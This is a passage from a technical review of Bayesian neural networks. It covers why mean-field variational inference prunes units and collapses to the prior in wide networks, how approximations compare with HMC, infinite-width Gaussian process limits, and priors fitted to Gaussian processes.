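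Each training example can rule out at most one direction from the kernel, so for a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights and 50,000 training images, the kernel contains at least 99.5% of the directions. Fadel and colleagues report better results than many baselines across several tasks and models, and conclude that approximate inference works when it respects this geometry. This supports the view that poor approximation, and not only the prior, has contributed to the poor results from Bayesian neural networks.

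A better approximation can also reflect more of the prior. Widening the distribution in the kernel directions barely affects the fit to the training data, so the KL term pulls σ_ker towards the prior's standard deviation. VIKING uses one variance for all of these directions, so it can't keep the distribution wide along harmless rescalings while narrowing it for the weights on always-black pixels, which made HMC fail on corrupted digits.

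## Width and overestimated variance in variational inference

Wider networks have more of the redundant directions that VIKING handles separately, so width should make the mean-field approximation worse. In the experiments on depth, the main fault was too little uncertainty in the gaps between clusters of data. In wide networks, mean-field inference also gives too much uncertainty for inputs that resemble the training data, and in the extreme its predictions don't depend on the training data at all. This can happen even when the prior and the likelihood are correct.

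### Hidden units that switch off

Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, fitted networks with one layer of 50 tanh units to six small regression datasets, using three Gaussian approximations. The simplest fixes the variances of the weights before training. Mean-field inference learns a variance for each weight, and the most flexible approximation also learns the correlations between weights within each layer. Greater flexibility allows a higher ELBO, so one would expect better predictions. The table gives average log scores on held-out data (higher is better), with HMC results from an earlier paper for comparison.

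| Dataset | Preset variances | Mean-field | Correlations within layers | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | −2.54 | −2.62 | −2.89 | −2.27 |
| Concrete | −3.07 | −3.00 | −3.24 | −2.72 |
| Energy | −0.58 | −0.57 | −1.16 | −0.93 |
| Power | −2.78 | −2.79 | −2.83 | −2.70 |
| Wine | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.98 | −0.91 |
| Yacht | −0.70 | −1.00 | −2.26 | −1.62 |

The most flexible approximation scored worst of the three on every dataset, though only narrowly on wine. This may be partly because Trippe and Turner could not use a trick that reduces noise in its gradients. Mean-field inference was clearly worse than preset variances only on the yacht data. The scores alone are therefore weak evidence, but the fitted networks have a specific fault.

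On the Boston housing data, 39 of the 50 hidden units had stopped contributing to the predictions. Each of these units had an output weight with a narrow distribution around zero, and its input weights had returned to the prior. Late in training, predictions on the training data got worse while the ELBO kept improving, which is a sign of underfitting.

Switching off a hidden unit can raise the ELBO because the KL term adds up over the weights. The Boston data have 13 inputs, so each unit has 13 incoming weights, a bias and one outgoing weight. Under an N(0, 1) prior, an outgoing weight with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01 adds about 4 nats to the KL term. The incoming weights then have almost no effect on the predictions and can return to the prior, where their KL is zero. In the exact posterior, a unit that the data hardly constrain would instead have a very uncertain outgoing weight.

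Trippe and Turner also checked whether poor optimisation or a wrong prior could explain the pruning. They drew the weights of a 50-unit network from the prior, used the network to generate datasets of 5, 25 and 100 points, and started the mean-field fit at the true weights with small variances. The fit still pruned many units, though fewer with more data. Functions drawn from the fitted distribution looked like staircases, with one step for each remaining unit. Because the model was correct and the fit started at the true weights, the mean-field objective must have caused the pruning.

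### Wide networks that ignore the data

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved what happens in the limit of infinite width. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The network is fully connected, with any number of hidden layers of M units, and divides the input to each layer after the first by √M.
- The activation function is odd, meaning φ(−a) = −φ(a), and its slope has an upper limit. Tanh and linear units qualify.
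- Every weight has an independent N(0, 1) prior, and the likelihood is Gaussian with constant noise.
- The dataset stays the same as M grows.
- The mean-field distribution is one that maximises the ELBO.

Under these conditions, the mean-field network's predictions converge to those of the prior. The exact posterior of the same network converges to a Gaussian process posterior, which fits the data. Foong, Farquhar and their colleagues had shown that good mean-field solutions exist in deep networks, but here a bad one has a higher ELBO.

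The proof is easiest to follow for one hidden layer, where

f(x) = (1/√M) Σₘ wₘ φ(aₘ(x))

The weights are independent, so the average of f is (1/√M) Σₘ E[wₘ] E[φ(aₘ(x))]. With an odd activation, E[φ(aₘ(x))] is zero unless the incoming weights have non-zero means. To predict anything other than zero on average, the network therefore needs non-zero means in both layers, and the KL term charges half the square of each mean. For an activation whose slope is at most 1, this leads to

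|E[f(x)]| ≤ (2/√M) (1 + ‖x‖/√D) KL

where D is the number of inputs.

The KL term can't grow to compensate. The prior is itself a mean-field distribution, with a KL of zero, so the best mean-field distribution must have an ELBO at least as high as the prior's. Its KL is therefore no larger than its gain in expected log-likelihood over the prior, and that gain has an upper bound that does not depend on the width. So the average prediction shrinks at least as fast as 1/√M. By a similar argument, the variance returns to its prior value. The gain in expected log-likelihood then vanishes, and the KL falls to zero.

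The exact posterior avoids this because it can fit the data while the mean of every weight stays at zero. In the linear network with 100 hidden units described earlier, the slope came entirely from small covariances between weights, which mean-field inference sets to zero. Posterior samples are consistent with this explanation. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization* examined two sampled networks of different sizes that both predicted well. The larger one kept a complex pattern of correlations, and the researchers saw no sign that it ignored the data.

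For Student-t and logistic likelihoods, Coker and colleagues proved only that the mean and variance of the predictions return to their prior values. Their theorem does not cover ReLU, which is not an odd function, and they constructed a dataset on which a wide ReLU network's average prediction does not approach the prior's. On other datasets, ReLU networks had a worse fit as they got wider, but not always because they approached the prior.

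*Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* (Huix, Durmus and colleagues, 2022) proved a collapse that also covers ReLU units and cross-entropy, for networks that divide their output by M instead of √M. This result is weaker evidence that the approximation is at fault, because with this scaling the prior concentrates on a single function as the width grows, so a fixed dataset would barely move the exact posterior either.

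The theorem also doesn't imply that networks of ordinary width must collapse, because its bounds take effect only when the width M is much larger than N^(L+1), where N is the number of examples and L the number of hidden layers. For one hidden layer and 1,000 examples, that means far more than a million units. In practice, collapse can occur at much smaller widths. With two training points whose target values were −1 and 1, the average predictions of networks with more than about 1,000 units stayed within roughly 0.01 of zero.

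### Harmonic means in linear regression

Odgers and colleagues studied linear regression, where both the exact posterior and the best mean-field approximation have formulas. The model predicts y as a weighted sum of P inputs plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and precision α. The posterior is then Gaussian with precision matrix

Λ = αI + XᵀX/σ²

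where each row of X is one training input. The best mean-field approximation has the exact posterior mean, so all its errors are in the variance. The part of the KL divergence that depends on the mean-field variances d₁, …, d_P is

½ Σₚ (Λₚₚ dₚ − log dₚ)

and setting its derivative to zero gives dₚ = 1/Λₚₚ.

Now let the exact posterior have variances δ₁, …, δ_P along its principal directions v₁, …, v_P. Write wₚq for the squared component of direction v_q along the axis of weight p, so that these shares sum to 1 for each weight. Then

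1/dₚ = Σ_q wₚq / δ_q

which makes dₚ a weighted harmonic mean of the exact variances. The exact variance of weight p is the ordinary weighted mean of the same numbers, Σ_q wₚq δ_q. A harmonic mean is never larger than the ordinary mean, and small entries dominate it. The harmonic mean of 0.01 and 1 is 0.0198, for example, while their ordinary mean is 0.505. Mean-field inference therefore never overestimates the variance of an individual weight, which is the usual complaint about it.

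Predictions depend on combinations of weights, and mean-field inference can overestimate the variance of these combinations. A harmonic mean is never smaller than its smallest entry, so the mean-field variance can't be too small in the direction where the exact posterior is narrowest. With the same prior for every weight, this is the direction in which the training inputs vary most. Odgers and colleagues also show that the P ratios of mean-field to exact variance along the principal directions always average 1, so an underestimate in some directions requires an overestimate in others.

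Their main theorem concerns the training inputs as a group. Averaged over all N of them, the mean-field variance of the prediction exceeds the exact variance by

(ασ²/N) × (sum of exact weight variances − sum of mean-field weight variances)

which is never negative. The more the approximation underestimates the variances of the weights, the more it overestimates the uncertainty at the training inputs.

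### A worked case

Suppose each of the P weights has prior variance 1, and all the training inputs lie along one direction that is spread evenly over the weights. If the data add a precision of 99 along this direction and none orthogonal to it, the exact posterior has a precision of 1 + 99 = 100 along it, and so a variance of 0.01. In every direction orthogonal to it, the posterior keeps the prior variance of 1.

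Each weight gets an equal share of the data's precision, so Λₚₚ = 1 + 99/P and every weight has mean-field variance P/(P + 99). The variance in every direction is therefore also P/(P + 99).

| Weights P | Exact variance along the data | Mean-field variance | Mean-field ÷ exact | Matching T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0198 | 2 | 0.505 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.139 | 14 | 0.072 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.564 | 56 | 0.018 |
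| 1,024 | 0.01 | 0.912 | 91 | 0.011 |

With two weights, the approximation has about the right width along the data but is far too narrow in the other direction, where its variance is 0.0198 and the exact posterior's is 1. With 1,024 weights, it is slightly too narrow in 1,023 directions and 91 times too wide in the one that matters for familiar inputs.

The last column gives the temperature at which a cold posterior corrects the error. As in the one-weight example, cooling multiplies every variance by T and does not change the mean, which is why Odgers and colleagues prefer it to tempering the likelihood. With two weights, T = 0.505 reduces the variance from 0.0198 to 0.01.

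The KL term explains why the approximation gets worse with P. To have a variance of 0.01 along the data direction, the mean-field distribution would have to narrow every weight's variance to 0.01. This adds 1.8 nats per weight to the KL term, or 3.6 nats for two weights and about 1,850 for 1,024. The exact posterior narrows only one direction, which adds 1.8 nats in total. Narrowing can raise the expected log-likelihood by at most about 49 nats, so with 1,024 weights it would lower the variational objective. Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022) had analysed nearly the same model in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*. They attributed the collapse to translation invariance, meaning that one can add to some weights and subtract from others without changing the likelihood.

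The table assumes that inputs keep the same length as P grows. Odgers and colleagues state that the mean-field variance returns to the prior's as P grows, and the proof in their appendix makes the same assumption by holding the exact variance along the data fixed. But the inputs they describe are a random number times a vector of P ones, so their squared length grows in proportion to P. Each weight's share of the precision then stays at 49.5, and the mean-field variance at 0.0198, however many weights there are. The exact variance keeps falling, to about 0.00002 at P = 1,024, where the mean-field variance is about 1,000 times too large. The overestimate grows in both cases, but the mean-field variance returns to the prior's only if the inputs do not get longer. Kurle and colleagues meet this condition by keeping the prior over functions the same for every P.

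### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Odgers and colleagues simulated this one-direction problem 10,000 times for P = 2 and for P = 1,024, with the correct prior and noise level. On familiar inputs, the test negative log-likelihood was best at a temperature below 1, where the mean-field predictions matched the exact ones. With 1,024 weights, the mean-field approximation at T = 1 predicted much worse than the single weight setting at the posterior's peak. Setting the temperature too low did much less harm than setting it too high, because the exact variance was much closer to zero than to the prior variance.

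The best temperature was different for test inputs at right angles to the data. With two weights, T above 1 was best, because mean-field inference underestimates the variance in that direction. With 1,024 weights, T = 1 was about right. No single temperature corrects the variance in every direction. In the worked case with 1,024 weights, T = 0.011 gives the right variance along the data but reduces it to 0.01 in all directions at right angles to the data, where it should be 1.

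They then moved to real regression datasets, replacing the raw inputs with 500 fixed bump-shaped functions of them. They learned the noise level, the prior variance and the width of the bumps by maximising the evidence. To get unfamiliar test data, they sorted the examples by one input variable and set aside part of the range. For each of 15 random splits, they tried 100 temperatures and picked the one that brought the mean-field predictions closest to the exact posterior's, by several measures of distance. On training data and familiar test data, the best temperature was below 1 on every dataset. On unfamiliar data, it was always higher than on familiar data, and often above 1.

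"Best" here means closest to the exact posterior. When the model is wrong, the closest approximation may not predict the test labels most accurately, and the gap can be large on unfamiliar data. Izmailov and colleagues found that mean-field networks often beat HMC on corrupted digits, and showed that a variational Gaussian with full covariance would share the exact posterior's weakness there. The regression experiment is therefore good evidence that mean-field inference distorts the posterior in the predicted direction, but weaker evidence that correcting the distortion improves real predictions.

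### How far the linear result reaches

The formulas above hold for models that are linear in their weights. In these models the mean is always right, so a cold posterior can correct the predictions on familiar inputs. In a neural network, several layers of weights multiply together, so the mean can be wrong as well as the variance.

Odgers and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence about networks. They used IVON to train two networks with two hidden layers, one 16 units wide and the other 512, on points from a sine curve. Both fitted the curve reasonably well on average, but the wider network's predictions were much more uncertain, which agrees with the theory. They did not compare the networks with a near-exact posterior or vary the temperature, so the experiment doesn't show that the wider network's uncertainty was wrong.

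In a larger example, *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (Harvey, Petrov and Hughes, 2025) adapted a ResNet-50, already trained on ImageNet, to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a Gaussian with one variance shared by all the weights. The model reached 28.6% accuracy with the standard ELBO, and 87.3% when the likelihood was multiplied by the number of weights divided by the number of examples. They report that predicting from the mean weights gives about the same accuracy as averaging over samples, so the standard ELBO gave a poor mean as well as a poor variance. Their method also learns the width of the prior and uses data augmentation, so the approximation may not account for the whole gap.

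Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, worked out how a network loses its mean. They took a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of M linear units and a prior over functions that settles down as M grows. They assumed that the training inputs are uncorrelated and have equal spread. In the best mean-field solution, at most one hidden unit has non-zero average weights, which is an exact version of the pruning that Trippe and Turner saw. Write n for the number of observations and r for the length of the least-squares slope vector. No unit is active at all once

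M > (n/σ²)² r² / d

An average slope of length s adds at least s√(dM) to the KL term and improves the expected log-likelihood by at most s r n/σ². Past the threshold, the increase in the KL term is larger for every s. With 40 observations, a noise variance of 20, two inputs and r = 2, any network with more than 8 hidden units predicts zero on average. If the noise variance is 0.4, the threshold is 20,000 units. Wide networks are therefore most at risk of this when the data are few or noisy.

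Tempering the likelihood multiplies the KL cost by T, and Zhang and Randrianarisoa asked how fast T must fall as the network widens.

| Temperature as the width M grows | Average prediction | Variance of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Falls more slowly than 1/√M, or stays at 1 | Zero, as in the prior | Prior variance |
| Proportional to 1/√M, with a small enough constant | Part of the way to least squares | Prior variance |
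| Falls faster than 1/√M but more slowly than 1/M | Least squares | Prior variance |
| Proportional to 1/M | Least squares | Between zero and the prior variance |
| Falls faster than 1/M | Least squares | Zero |

No row of the table matches both the mean and the variance of the exact posterior. In the simulation, the exact posterior had a mean of 1.026 and a variance of 0.25 at the test input. A temperature chosen to match the mean left the variance near its prior value of 0.5, while one chosen to match the variance gave a mean near 2.051, the least-squares prediction.

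Zhang and Randrianarisoa leave cold posteriors for later work, but the same comparison shows how cooling affects the mean. Cooling strengthens the prior as much as the likelihood, so the ratio between the penalty for an average slope and the resulting improvement in fit is the same at every temperature. Past the threshold width, the average prediction stays at zero even as T falls to zero. Ordinary training with the weight decay that this prior implies would also end at zero, although the exact posterior average fits the data. Cooling therefore helps only if the approximation has kept a reasonable mean.

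This may be why the large IVON networks that Shen and colleagues trained did not collapse. IVON sets its prior through the weight decay, and ordinary training can fit the data with the usual weight decay values. IVON's variances could then stay close to the prior's while its means fit the data well. That would be consistent with Fadel and colleagues' finding that IVON learns nearly the same variance for every weight.

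Overestimated variance is another possible cause of the cold posterior effect, along with data augmentation and clean labels, but only for approximations that ignore correlations between weights. It could help explain why variational inference needed a smaller KL term in so many papers, but not why Wenzel and colleagues' networks improved when cooled, because their sampler doesn't assume independent weights.

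## Comparing priors and posteriors as distributions over functions

Mean-field inference can underestimate the uncertainty in every weight and still overestimate the uncertainty in predictions for familiar inputs. Whether an approximation looks too narrow or too wide therefore depends on whether one examines the weights or the predictions, and only the predictions matter to users. Weights are also a poor basis for comparing distributions because many weight settings give the same function. In a network with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units, there are about 3 × 10^79 ways to reorder the units and flip their signs without changing any output.

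Two distributions over a network's weights can differ greatly yet imply the same distribution over functions. Let f(x) = w₁φ(u₁x) + w₂φ(u₂x). Distribution A centres both weights of the first unit on 1 and both weights of the second on 2. Distribution B does the reverse, and every weight has a standard deviation of 0.1. The KL divergence between A and B is 200 nats, which would normally mean that they have almost nothing in common. But they imply exactly the same distribution over functions, so the divergence over functions is zero. In general, the divergence over functions can be smaller than the divergence over weights but never larger.

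### Approximations measured against HMC

In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov combined 200 HMC chains on a one-dimensional regression problem and treated the result as the true predictive distribution. A deep ensemble quickly got closer to this distribution as they added networks, and it was about as uncertain as HMC between the clusters of data. Mean-field inference stayed about equally far from the HMC result no matter how many samples they drew. They attribute this to redundancy, since samples from one mode give similar functions and add little to the average.

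Izmailov and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for ResNet-20, with their long HMC chains as the reference. They used two measures. Write p̂ for the class probabilities from HMC, p for those from another method, and n for the number of test images. Agreement is the share of images for which p̂ and p have the same most probable class. Total variation is

(1/n) Σᵢ ½ Σⱼ |p̂(j | xᵢ) − p(j | xᵢ)|

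where j runs over the classes. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

Top-class agreement and total variation can conflict. If HMC gives two classes 51% and 49% and another method gives them 49% and 51%, the top classes differ but the total variation is only 0.02. If HMC gives 95% and 5% and the other method gives 55% and 45%, the top classes match but the total variation is 0.40.

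| Method | Agreement, CIFAR-10 | Total variation, CIFAR-10 | Agreement, corrupted images | Total variation, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Single SGD network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |
| Mean-field inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.0% | 0.214 |
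| The same with momentum | 92.0% | 0.109 | 79.0% | 0.203 |
| Momentum and step-size cycles | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| Momentum, cycles and preconditioning | 91.0% | 0.111 | 79.7% | 0.205 |

The first row gives a rough upper limit on how closely a method can match HMC, since even separate HMC chains choose different classes for 6% of the ordinary images. Mean-field inference is the furthest from HMC of the methods that average over weights. Izmailov and colleagues write that deep ensembles beat the two simplest Langevin samplers on total variation for CIFAR-10, but their own figures show the reverse. The ensemble beats those samplers only in agreement on corrupted images. An ensemble of 50 therefore seems about as close to the posterior as a simple stochastic gradient sampler.

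Accuracy is a poor guide to how closely a method's predictions match HMC's. On corrupted images, the single SGD network and HMC are almost equally accurate, at 71.0% and 70.9%, but they choose the same class only 72% of the time. On the same images, the samplers with step-size cycles are closer to HMC than plain Langevin dynamics is, but less accurate. This fits Izmailov and colleagues' later finding that the prior causes HMC's failure on corrupted images.

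Better calibration also doesn't mean a method is closer to HMC. Deep ensembles and mean-field inference had the best-calibrated predictions on CIFAR-10, but the Langevin samplers' confidence was closer to HMC's. HMC was less confident than its accuracy justified.

These figures are also relevant to the 2020 argument against the prior. The sampler in the last row of the table, which is the most similar to the one Wenzel and colleagues used, chose a different class from HMC for 9% of images even without data augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues advise caution in drawing conclusions about true Bayesian neural networks from stochastic gradient samplers or mean-field inference.

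### A competition to match HMC

NeurIPS 2021 hosted a competition in which entrants tried to reproduce HMC's predictions. The organisers' page, *neurips bdl competition* (2021), describes a light track with CIFAR-10 alone and an extended track that added medical images and regression problems. On CIFAR-10, every entrant had to use the same AlexNet, a plain convolutional network, so the scores can't be compared with those for ResNet-20.

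Shen and colleagues, whose team won both tracks, report the results of the top three entries. The last column is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

| Entry | Agreement, CIFAR-10 | Total variation, CIFAR-10 | Agreement, medical images | Total variation, medical images | Distance, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-IVON | 78.7% | 0.198 | 88.4% | 0.099 | 0.094 |
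| Multi-SWAG | 77.8% | 0.219 | 89.0% | 0.098 | 0.166 |
| Sequential anchored ensembles | 77.3% | 0.210 | 87.5% | 0.107 | 0.116 |

Multi-IVON runs an early version of IVON several times and mixes the resulting Gaussians with equal weight. Multi-SWAG does the same with SWAG, and the third entry is a variant of the deep ensemble. According to *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), the organisers' account, the competition received hundreds of submissions, and all the winning entries covered more than one mode of the posterior.

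IVON ignores correlations between weights, so the winning entry approximated each mode only crudely, yet it did best on two of the three tasks. This suggests that covering several modes matters more than capturing the exact shape of each, although the winning margins were small. Even the winning entry chose a different class from HMC for more than a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images. Some of that disagreement may be sampling error in the HMC reference, but methods of this kind are not interchangeable with the posterior.

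Researchers can also test an approximation without reference samples. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in two batches, with the posterior from the first batch serving as the prior for the second. Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, tested properties of this kind on synthetic regression and real image classification. Variational inference, the Laplace approximation, SWAG and stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics did not update consistently, and their predictions lost information from old data as new data came in. Poor predictions from these methods are therefore weak evidence against the prior.

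### Networks of infinite width

HMC is only exact in the long run, but for one kind of network the exact posterior is available directly. Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that a Bayesian neural network becomes a Gaussian process as its hidden layer grows. Take

f(x) = (1/√M) Σₘ wₘ φ(uₘ · x)

with independent N(0, 1) priors on the weights. Under the prior, f(x) is a scaled sum of M independent terms with the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, its values at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian as M grows. The average is zero, so the covariance function, or kernel, describes the whole prior:

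k(x, x′) = E[φ(u · x) φ(u · x′)]

For regression with Gaussian noise of variance σ², the posterior then has a formula. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, k* the vector of kernel values between the training inputs and a new input x*, and y the training targets. The prediction at x* has

mean = k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*

The formula involves no sampler and no variational family, so any remaining error comes from the model. The main obstacle is the size of K, which has 2.5 billion entries for 50,000 images. Exact inference also requires a regression likelihood, so researchers usually classify images by treating the class labels as numbers to predict.

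In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), Jaehoon Lee, Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues found that infinitely wide fully connected networks predicted better than finite ones trained by gradient descent, but that finite convolutional networks did better than infinite ones. Roman Novak, Lechao Xiao and colleagues had found in 2019 that carefully tuned finite convolutional networks could significantly outperform the matching Gaussian processes.

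The fully connected result counts against the idea that independent Gaussian weights are a bad prior in general, since they predict well here without inference error. The convolutional result can't come from bad inference either, but the Gaussian prior may not be at fault, because the infinite-width limit also changes the model. The kernel doesn't depend on the labels, so an infinite network can't adapt its hidden features to the task as a finite network does. Novak and colleagues also proved that, without pooling layers, an infinite convolutional network is the same Gaussian process whether or not its filters share weights across the image. Weight sharing is a large part of why convolutional networks suit images. A finite ResNet-20 with a Gaussian prior on its weights outperformed ordinary training when sampled with HMC, so losing feature learning and the benefit of weight sharing is a more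 likely explanation than the shape of the prior on each weight.

Adlam and colleagues had shown on CIFAR-10 that the limit doesn't remove the cold posterior effect either. That leaves the prior over functions and the likelihood as possible causes, which are hard to separate in classification.

The kernel also makes it possible to calculate what the standard prior assumes about functions. Suppose two inputs of equal length have a cosine similarity of ρ, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In an infinitely wide ReLU network without biases, one hidden layer turns ρ into an output correlation of

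ρ′ = (1/π) [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ (π − arccos ρ)]

and each further layer applies the same formula to the result.

| Hidden layers | Output correlation, inputs with ρ = 0 | Output correlation, inputs with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

With eight layers, a typical function drawn from this prior gives similar outputs for unrelated inputs. Adding more layers pushes both correlations towards 1, and at 1 the functions are constant.

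### What the architecture contributes

Wilson and Izmailov argue that a distribution over weights has meaning only in combination with an architecture, which turns even a vague prior on weights into a structured distribution over functions. They distinguish a model's support, the range of datasets it can produce, from its inductive biases, the relative probabilities it gives to those datasets. They think a good model should have very wide support and put most of its probability on the kind of data people encounter in practice.

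Part of their evidence comes from untrained networks. Randomly initialised convolutional networks do well at removing noise from images and filling in missing parts. In another experiment they cite, a simple kernel method classified 54% of CIFAR-10 images correctly from raw pixels, and 71% after the images had passed through an untrained convolutional network. Adding a penalty on the weights, which corresponds to narrowing the prior, raised accuracy by only another two percentage points.

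They also drew weights for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, from Gaussian priors of several widths and measured how strongly its outputs for pairs of handwritten digits were correlated. Pairs from the same class always had a higher correlation than pairs from different classes. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, performance depended little on the prior's width once the prior was wide enough. Izmailov and colleagues later found similar results using HMC and concluded that the architecture matters much more than the details of the prior on the weights.

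This evidence is compatible with Wenzel and colleagues' finding that each network drawn from the standard prior favours the same few classes for every image. In the table above, the more similar pair always has the higher output correlation, as Wilson and Izmailov would predict. But with eight layers the two correlations are 0.87 and 0.83, so most of the variation between sampled functions is a shift that all inputs share. A prior can therefore give similar images more correlated outputs even when most functions drawn from it nearly ignore the image.

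Gelada and Buckman object that the quality of a Bayesian neural network's uncertainty depends completely on its prior over functions, which practitioners choose more or less arbitrarily. One reason to worry is that neural networks can fit CIFAR-10 perfectly even when the labels are random, so the prior must include functions that generalise very badly. Wilson and Izmailov answer that Gaussian processes can also fit random labels. Theirs reached 100% training accuracy on random labels and 10.4% test accuracy, which is about chance. The same model trained on the true labels scored 54.3% on the test set. A prior should be judged by how much probability it gives to each kind of function. Wilson and Izmailov's estimate of the evidence, p(D), fell for both the Gaussian process and a neural network as they randomised more of the labels.

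That answers the claim that flexibility alone makes the prior bad. It doesn't show that the prior is good, because even a poor prior could favor real labels over random ones. The flat results across widths are also inconclusive, because they compare priors from the same family. A better test is to change the distribution over functions deliberately and see whether predictions improve.

### Fitting the weight prior to a Gaussian process

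In *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020) started from a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel. The kernel's amplitude sets how far functions typically range, and its lengthscale sets how quickly they vary. They then adjusted the prior on the network's weights until networks sampled from it produced functions like those of the Gaussian process.

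They compare the two distributions at a finite set of inputs, such as 100 points for a small regression problem, by the Wasserstein-1 distance, a relative of the one used in the competition. Computing it directly is intractable, but it has an equivalent form:

W₁ = max over φ of E[φ(f_GP)] − E[φ(f_NN)]

where f_GP and f_NN are the function values at the chosen inputs, and φ ranges over functions whose slope never exceeds 1. Tran and colleagues represent φ by a second, small neural network. They train it for about 200 steps to tell the two sets of samples apart, change the weight prior by one step to reduce the difference, and repeat. The method needs only samples from the two distributions. An earlier approach used the KL divergence, which requires an estimate of the entropy of the network's functions. In their tests it improved the match at first and then made it worse.

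The simplest version of their weight prior is a Gaussian with one variance for the weights and one for the biases in each layer. A hierarchical version makes these variances random, each with its own distribution, and fits those distributions. Fitting either version requires no labels. On MNIST, each LeNet-5 drawn from the standard N(0, 1) prior put nearly all its probability on a single class for the whole dataset, while draws from the fitted priors spread it evenly across the classes.

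The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. They sampled every posterior with stochastic gradient HMC, a small-batch relative of full HMC.

| Prior | LeNet-5 | VGG-16 | PreResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian, T = 1 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 85.3% |
| Standard Gaussian, cooled | 74.1% | 82.3% | 87.7% |
| Fitted Gaussian, T = 1 | 75.2% | 83.3% | 86.9% |
| Hierarchical, not fitted, T = 1 | 75.2% | 86.0% | 87.3% |
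| Hierarchical, fitted, T = 1 | 76.5% | 87.0% | 88.2% |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 71.1% | 82.0% | 87.8% |

The fitted hierarchical prior performed best in every column, and at T = 1 it beat the cooled standard prior. The network, likelihood and sampler were the same for each prior, so this is good evidence that the standard prior lowers accuracy.

Most of the improvement came from putting a prior on each layer's scale, the 1990s remedy that Wenzel and colleagues had not tried, rather than from fitting the prior to a Gaussian process. Making the variances random, with no fitting, raised VGG-16's accuracy from 81.5% to 86.0%, and the fitting added one more point. On PreResNet-20, the two steps added 1.9 and 0.9 points.

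The results are weaker evidence on whether cooling is needed. Tran and colleagues cooled only the standard Gaussian prior, so their experiments don't show whether the fitted priors would also have improved at lower temperatures. They also chose the temperature from a list whose highest value was 0.5, which meant they had to cool LeNet-5 even though it did better at T = 1. Cooling improved PreResNet-20 by 2.4 points without augmentation, so augmentation can't be the only reason cooling helps. However, Izmailov and colleagues had found that cooling hurt a similar network without augmentation. The two groups scaled the weights and ran their samplers differently, and neither set of results shows which difference matters.

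Fitted priors also helped on corrupted images, where PreResNet-20 with the fitted hierarchical prior beat a deep ensemble at every level of corruption. They did less well in some deep regression networks. On a protein dataset, the fitted Gaussian prior reduced the error from 4.38 to 3.66 with two hidden layers, but with eight layers its error was 4.59, slightly worse than the standard prior's 4.53. The fitted hierarchical prior still helped at that depth.

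There is no reason to think a smooth Gaussian process is the right prior for photographs, and Tran and colleagues call the choice heuristic. With a one-layer network, an exhaustive search over 6,561 combinations of prior variances found marginally better settings than their method, though it took nearly three months of processor time. Whether a prior works well may also depend on the inference method. When they tuned a prior with the Laplace approximation and then used it with their sampler, it did worse on CIFAR-10 than the standard Gaussian.

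### Variational inference over functions

Instead of translating a Gaussian process into a prior on weights, one can use it as the prior directly. Shengyang Sun, Guodong Zhang and colleagues proposed this in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019). They keep a distribution q over the network's weights but change the penalty in the ELBO to compare functions:

E_q[log p(D | f)] − KL(q(f) ‖ p(f))

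Here q(f) is the distribution over functions that the weights imply, and p(f) is the prior process. A function has infinitely many values, so the divergence between q(f) and p(f) is defined as its largest value over all finite sets of inputs. In practice, the estimate uses a modest number of points, some from the training data and some from elsewhere. The objective therefore depends directly on the uncertainty away from the data, unlike the ordinary ELBO.

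Tran and colleagues point out that the gradient estimate can be inaccurate when the inputs have many dimensions. On small regression datasets, their sampler with a fitted Gaussian prior beat Sun and colleagues' method on most problems. Both methods start from Gaussian processes, so the inference probably accounts for some of the difference, but they didn't use the same process.

David Burt, Sebastian Ober and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (2020). For a broad class of networks and Gaussian process priors, the divergence over functions is infinite, so the objective is minus infinity for any weights and cannot be optimised.

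A simple model shows why. Suppose the approximation contains only constant functions, f(x) = b, where b is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Its outputs at any two inputs are exactly equal. A Gaussian process prior that gives each output a variance of 1 and the pair a correlation of 0.5 assigns probability zero to exact equality. The KL divergence is therefore infinite, as it is whenever the approximation puts all its probability where the prior puts none. A real network has the same problem. If it has P weights, its outputs at more than P inputs lie on a surface with at most P dimensions, and a typical Gaussian process gives that surface no probability.

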